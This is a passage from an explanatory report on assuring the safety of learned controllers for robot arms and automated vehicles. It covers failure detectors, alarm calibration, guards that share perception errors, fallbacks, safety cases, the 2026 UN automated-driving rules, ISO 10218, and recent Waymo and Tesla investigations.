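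The account includes no failure rates for this design and no description of how the layer ranks the paths. Ranking them is difficult when the two systems detect different things on the road. If the conventional system brakes for an object and the network does not, the arbiter has to determine whether the object is a child or a plastic bag. Always choosing the more cautious path would be simple, but the car would then make every unnecessary stop that either system proposed.

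Switching can also cause problems. Suppose the network plans to pass a parked van on the left while the conventional system plans to stop behind it. If the arbiter switches to the conventional system halfway through the pass, the car could stop in the oncoming lane. Before switching, the arbiter therefore has to check that the car can safely follow the new path from its current position.

The takeover rule in *Real-DRL* depends only on the robot's measured state, so it doesn't need to compare two plans. However, it can't respond to hazards that those measurements miss.

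### Noticing that a run is going wrong

A failure detector estimates whether the controller is failing or about to fail, so that another component or a person can step in. It doesn't need to compute the right command.

A timer is enough to detect some failures. In Cowling's study, an alarm set to go off after a few seconds without movement would have caught every attempt in which the arm never started. Catching an arm that moves steadily toward the wrong object requires a better detector.

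Detectors can measure how much the camera images differ from those in the training data, or how much several separately trained networks disagree about the next action. They can also use the numbers that a vision-language-action model computes internally before it outputs an action. A small network can learn to turn these numbers into a failure score, but it needs examples of both successful and failed runs.

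Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, combine three signals for an arm that grasps objects:

- whether the object is near the centre of the camera's view
- how closely the image resembles those in the demonstrations, according to the controller's own image-processing layers
- how well the gripper's position matches a good grasp

A small network weights the signals according to the stage of the task. For example, the camera's view matters during the approach, but the gripper unavoidably blocks it during the grasp. When the signals were weighted equally, the combined score classified all 152 successful test runs as unsafe.

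The combined score $h_t$ describes only the current step. To predict later trouble, Ahmed and Begum trained a second network on the targets

$$y_t=\min(h_t,\;0.99\,y_{t+1}),$$

with a final value of 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one. A step that looks fine but comes 50 steps before a failure gets a target of −0.6 or lower. If the network's estimate falls below zero, the system adjusts the proposed action in small steps until the estimate is positive again. TAIL-Safe is therefore both a detector and a filter.

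The guard was trained on about 500 simulated runs per task, roughly 40 percent of them failures. Ahmed and Begum moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, turned them by up to 30 degrees and added noise. The controller had learned from 45 demonstrations per task.

On single steps, TAIL-Safe missed 0.84 percent of unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 1.58 percent of safe ones. In a whole-run test, the combined score recognised all 152 successful runs and 116 of the 118 failed ones. But the network that weights the signals was trained on 270 runs, also made up of 152 successes and 118 failures. If these were the same runs, the whole-run result is weak evidence of how well the score would work on new runs.

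The warning time is unclear because Ahmed and Begum report an average of 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 20 centimetres in 410 milliseconds and about 1 centimetre in 23 milliseconds. The controller acts every 50 milliseconds, so a 23-millisecond warning could come too late to change even the next action.

On the real arm, the controller with TAIL-Safe succeeded in all 50 attempts at picking up a sweet and all 50 at putting one in a bowl. Without TAIL-Safe, the reported success rates were 25 and 20 percent. The 25 percent can't be exact, since it would mean 12.5 successes in 50 attempts, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. These results cover task completion; the experiment didn't measure contact force or include people. Ahmed and Begum also warn that the estimates become unreliable if objects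 move further than in the simulated runs.

### Setting the alarm threshold

TAIL-Safe uses zero as a fixed threshold. Conformal calibration instead chooses a threshold from test runs and limits the rate of false alarms:

1. Run the controller and keep $n$ successful runs.
2. Record the highest failure score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
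4. Set the threshold at the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

With 50 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the position is $51\times0.95=48.45$, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5 percent, on average over possible sets of calibration runs. A 5 percent limit needs at least 19 successful runs, and a 1 percent limit needs at least 99.

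This limit doesn't cover missed failures. A detector that produces random scores could be calibrated the same way to raise false alarms in about 5 percent of successful runs, but it would catch only about 5 percent of failures. To limit misses in the same way, engineers have to calibrate on failed runs. A good controller rarely fails, so collecting 19 failures on the real machine may take a very long time, and simulated failures may produce different scores from real ones.

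The guarantee can also fail if conditions change. For example, dimmer light might raise the scores of every run, including successful ones, and cause far more false alarms than planned.

Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate can be too high for daily use. Suppose a controller fails in 1 run out of 1,000, and the detector catches every failure. In 100,000 runs, it would raise about 100 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones. An arm might lose a few seconds to each false alarm, but a car that stopped for no reason on one trip in 20 would be a hazard. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but usually delays correct ones.

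### When the guard makes the same mistake

A guard that uses the controller's own perception may share its errors. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian and the guard gets its list of obstacles from the same network, the guard will not account for the pedestrian either.

Suppose the controller and the guard each miss 1 percent of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. But if the guard misses 20 percent of the obstacles the controller misses, for instance because low sun blinds them both, then both miss 1 obstacle in 500.

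Training a second network on the same data may not help much. Ahmed and Begum trained five controllers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, then used the disagreement among the controllers as a warning signal. The signal was barely better than guessing, with a 52.5 percent chance of scoring a random unsafe state higher than a random safe one. When the controllers failed, they tended to produce the same wrong action.

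TAIL-Safe is partly open to the same objection. It uses the controller's own image-processing layers to score how familiar a scene looks, so the score stays high if those layers represent a strange object the same way as a familiar one. The grasp signal uses a separate network to find the object. If that network finds nothing, the grasp score drops to zero and the system becomes more cautious. But both networks use the same wrist camera, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

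A guard that shares the controller's perception can still help, because many failures happen after the controller has received the right information. A copycat controller may receive a clear image of a pedestrian and still repeat its last action. A filter that uses the same camera but calculates the distance separately could brake in time. The inertia problem and an arm that never starts are also failures to act on good images.

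To catch perception errors, the guard needs a source of information other than the controller's. Radar can measure the distance to a car that low sun hides from a camera. A force sensor can detect contact that was not predicted from camera images, and a laser scanner at the edge of a robot's workspace can detect a person without recognising what the arm is doing. These sensors also give wrong readings, and the designer must decide which to trust when they disagree.

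### Stopping safely

When a guard detects a problem it can't correct, the machine needs a fallback, a simple action that is safe enough and doesn't require the learned controller. A robot arm can often hold its position using its joint motors and brakes, without a camera, until a person clears the fault.

Holding still isn't always safe for an arm. An arm pressing someone's hand against a table should release the pressure. If it is holding a pan over a flame, it should move the pan away, which may require some of the perception that has just failed. Cutting the power can let an arm without brakes drop. Designers therefore have to choose the fallback for each task and test it with the loads the arm will carry.

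A car in traffic needs time and distance to stop, and something has to steer it until it does. At 30 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. The network's last path may be too short for this. If it covers four seconds, as LTF's plans did in the Wisconsin van, the car would have to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to stop before the path ran out. That is close to an emergency stop, and a driver behind may not react in time.

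A stopped car in a motorway lane is also a danger to others, so reaching the hard shoulder is usually better. But to get there, the car has to find a gap, change lanes and check that the shoulder is clear. A fallback that can do all this is a second driving system, which can fail in its own ways. It needs its own power, computer and sensors, or the fault that stopped the first system could stop it too.

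Driver-assistance systems such as openpilot leave most of the fallback to the driver, who has to keep watching the road. A robotaxi has nobody to take over immediately, so its fallback has to work on every road in its operational design domain, including tunnels and bridges with no shoulder, where stopping in the lane may be the only option.

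## From test evidence to approval and updates in service

Each test or guard supports only a limited statement about a controller. Developers have to combine these statements into a judgement about one particular use before release, then check after release whether that judgement was right.

### A safety case for a delivery van

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims about what should be true, evidence from test results and other records, and the reasons the evidence supports the claims.

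Suppose a frozen network, trained to imitate human driving, drives a delivery van around a business park at up to 5 metres per second. An emergency brake with its own radar operates independently of the network. The developers claim that the van will hit at most 1 in 100,000 of the pedestrians who cross its path.

They argue that a collision can happen only if the network fails to yield and the brake then fails to stop the van. If the network fails in at most 1 crossing in 100 and the brake in at most 1 in 1,000, both fail in at most 1 crossing in 100,000.

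| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails to yield in at most 1 crossing in 100 | 299 staged crossings on a test track with the brake switched off, no failures | Staged crossings resemble real ones |
| It also yields in unusual situations | Thousands of closed-loop simulations | The simulator is accurate in those situations |
| Its plans arrive in time | Hardware-in-the-loop tests | The van's computer is no busier in service |
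| The brake fails in at most 1 crossing in 1,000 | 2,995 tests of the brake with simulated radar signals, no failures | The brake's failures are unrelated to the network's |
| The whole van works on the route | Supervised driving | The safety driver did not hide faults by taking over early |

Held-out scoring doesn't appear in the table because it only helped the developers choose which network to test.

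The weakest assumption is that network failures and brake failures are unrelated. The brake tests measure how often the brake fails in general, but the combined rate depends on how often it fails in crossings where the network also fails. A child who steps out from behind a parked lorry may be hidden from both the cameras and the radar. If the brake fails in 5 percent of the crossings where the network fails, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the claimed rate.

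Measuring the brake's failure rate in those crossings would take 2,995 network failures without a brake failure. At one network failure per 100 crossings, that means about 300,000 crossings, as many as testing the original claim directly would take. Splitting the claim in two therefore saves testing only if the developers can justify the assumption some other way.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about systems with learned components. The templates include "argument defeaters", which are possible reasons why an argument is wrong. In the van's case, the hidden child is one, and the developers could respond by staging that situation, slowing the van beside parked vehicles or keeping it off streets with roadside parking.

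Data from service can then test the assumptions. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) gives monitoring this role. If the network fails in at most 1 crossing in 100, the brake should need to activate no more than about 20 times in 2,000 crossings. If it correctly activates 60 times, the track tests missed something, even if nobody has been hurt.

### The UN rules of June 2026

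On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving, based on the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as the EU and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the Global Technical Regulation as a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

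Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month, but a formal United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation needed only the June vote, in which the United States, China and the EU supported it, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

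The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. They don't cover driver assistance, where a person has to watch the road throughout. A cloned network could therefore fall under Regulation 185 in a robotaxi but not in a driver-assistance product.

Manufacturers have four main duties:

- **Safety management.** They need an audited system for finding and controlling risks, from development until the vehicles leave service.
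- **Testing.** They have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulation tools are credible.
- **Safety case.** They have to submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Monitoring in service.** They have to track how the vehicles perform, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and equip each vehicle to record data about them.

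The approval authority can also run its own tests. The European Commission, in a proposal for the guidance on these tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), suggests choosing situations based on the system's operational design domain and safety case. The proposal would allow simulated tests within the limits of the simulation tool. Those limits can differ between measurements, as the J-turn tests in CARLA showed.

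The rules set few fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, quotes the draft requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology. A network trained only on recordings must therefore meet the same requirements as any other system, and the manufacturer must explain in the safety case why its evidence is sufficient.

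The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety principles, points out that this is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. But it is hard to measure. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, and no method would count as better than another.

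One manufacturer might compare crash rates and another might compare behaviour in staged situations, such as how early the car brakes for a cyclist. Crash rates measure harm more directly, but deaths are too rare to compare before release. Behaviour can be compared before release, but the result depends on which situations the manufacturer stages.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan in October 2026 for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan matters particularly for frozen controllers, because every vehicle with the same weights has the same fault. China has gone further than the template. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

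### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle type before sale. None of these standards deals specifically with the safety of automated driving. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

The US vote for the Global Technical Regulation did not change this. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country is expected to start the process of adopting the rules but can decline if it explains why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case that each manufacturer designs for itself.

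The road-safety agency NHTSA can investigate a possible defect after release and require a recall. For a software fault, a recall usually means an update, which the manufacturer can often send over the air. The agency learns of faults from complaints, from news reports, and from the crash reports that companies must file for both automated driving and driver assistance. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew this reporting requirement in a reduced form focused on safety-critical information.

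Under type approval, an authority can question the weakest assumption in a safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, federal investigators may not examine that assumption until after a failure. Type approval can still miss faults because the authority mainly sees evidence the manufacturer collected.

### What ISO 10218 asks of a robot cell

Robot arms have no equivalent of Regulation 185. The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was last revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the objects it handles, the fences and the sensors. The company that assembles the cell must assess the risks of all these together, because even a slow, light arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

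The revision gives more detailed requirements than the 2011 edition for safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone comes near. It also includes ISO's previously separate guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. It uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the task as well as the arm.

Many of these safety functions must reach performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this for a learned controller by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years with one arm. Engineers therefore put the safety functions in separate equipment whose reliability they can calculate from its design and components.

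The separate equipment has to work whatever motion the network commands. Engineers don't know a learned controller's path and speed in advance, as they do with a programmed arm, so they have to assume the arm may move toward a person at the highest speed the equipment allows.

Suppose a robot arm's speed limit is 1 metre per second, the arm starts braking 0.1 seconds after a scanner detects someone, and it takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 centimetres and the arm covers 25. The scanner must detect the person at least 89 centimetres away, plus an allowance for reaching arms and measurement errors. If the arm can move at 2 metres per second and takes 0.5 seconds to stop once it starts braking, the 89 centimetres becomes 1.66 metres. A lower speed limit saves floor space but slows the work.

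When people may touch the arm, the cell has to limit contact force and pressure. ISO's earlier guidance gave 140 newtons as the limit for sustained force on a hand. *SafeVLA-Bench* set its limit at 200 newtons, so a simulated run could pass that test with a force too high for a trapped hand. Conversely, a cell can protect people well even if its arm keeps knocking over bottles.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

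US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta slowed for a stopped bus and then drove past it. A news report about the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo had updated the software on every affected vehicle by 17 November, according to documents filed with NHTSA and cited in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another illegal school bus passing on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district also counted five in November, though some of those may have happened before the update was complete.

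On 5 December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the update.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, describes the sequence in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

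1. The empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
2. It asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove on past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed, and nobody was hit.

In this case the car had stopped correctly, but it drove on after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A simulation of the driving software would have revealed the problem only if it included wrong answers from the assistant. The safety case for such a car therefore has to cover the remote assistants, including what they can see and what the car does if their answer conflicts with its sensors.

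Waymo wrote in August 2026 that a separate onboard system checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The check can apply the school-bus rule only if it has correct information about the bus. If it uses the assistant's answer and that answer is wrong, the check will be wrong too.

The NTSB's account doesn't describe how Waymo tested its update, so the public evidence about it comes mainly from later trips. The incidents in December and January show that the update did not eliminate illegal passing, but determining whether it made illegal passing less common would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update.

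In March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating the cause, and nothing in the public record links the fault to how the software was trained. Waymo trains in simulation as well as on recordings, so its cars are not examples of controllers trained only on recorded data.

### Tesla and the red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction against a red light and then crashed.

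The reports came from drivers' complaints, news stories and the crash reports that companies have to file. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since taken action to correct the problem there. Engineers can check such a correction by driving through the same junction repeatedly, but success there is only weak evidence that the system will handle junctions with different signals or layouts.

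It is not publicly known whether Tesla's network learned only from recordings. The car might have failed to detect the light, assigned it to the wrong lane or copied drivers who ran red lights. Each cause would need a different correction, and the incident reports alone are not enough to identify which one occurred.

Tesla's safety argument also relies on the driver noticing the car's mistakes in time. A driver who has seen the car stop at hundreds of red lights may pay less attention to the next one. Tests with trained safety drivers may therefore overestimate how reliably ordinary owners would step in.

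### What fleet crash figures can show

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers. The Department for Transport quotes its figures, which cover 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Per mile, the fleet had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the areas where its cars operated.

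A second study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92 percent lower. Insurance claims avoid some of the gaps in police records, but they depend on liability as well as the number of crashes.

The injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. A fleet that averages about seven such claims over this distance could have had only two by chance. The data are therefore consistent with a reduction of about 72 to 99 percent, and even a 72 percent reduction would be large.

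There are several objections to these comparisons:

- Waymo supplied the data on its own cars, and its employees carried out much of the analysis.
- Average human drivers are an easier standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules.
- The results combine successive versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the latest one.
- They apply to one company's cars on the roads where it chose to operate.

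The second objection is unlikely to reverse the result for serious injuries. If drunk or distracted drivers caused 30 percent of the human crashes, removing those crashes would lower the human figure from 100 to 70. Waymo's figure of 15 would still be 79 percent lower.

Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. The illegal passings in Austin would not count if no child was hit. A fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. Waymo's record is also not evidence that a network trained only on recordings would be equally safe.

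### Why robot arms have no comparable record

Cars drive in public, where police, cameras and other road users can record what they do, and companies can calculate crashes per mile. Robot arms mostly work on private premises. Hours worked or grasps completed could serve as the unit of exposure, but an hour of packing biscuits involves different risks from an hour of handling knives.

Reporting rules also don't cover most faults. US employers must report deaths, amputations and injuries that put a worker in hospital, but not dropped objects or excessive force that hurt nobody. An employer may name the machine in an injury report without stating whether a fixed program or a learned controller moved it. Without that information and the number of hours worked, nobody can calculate whether learned controllers injure people more or less often than programmed ones.

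A buyer of a learned arm therefore has to rely mainly on the supplier's tests and the cell's separate protective equipment. Factories could start to collect the missing evidence from service by logging the controller version, operating hours, protective stops and excessive forces for every arm. If sites shared these logs, they could also check whether a fault appeared only after an update.
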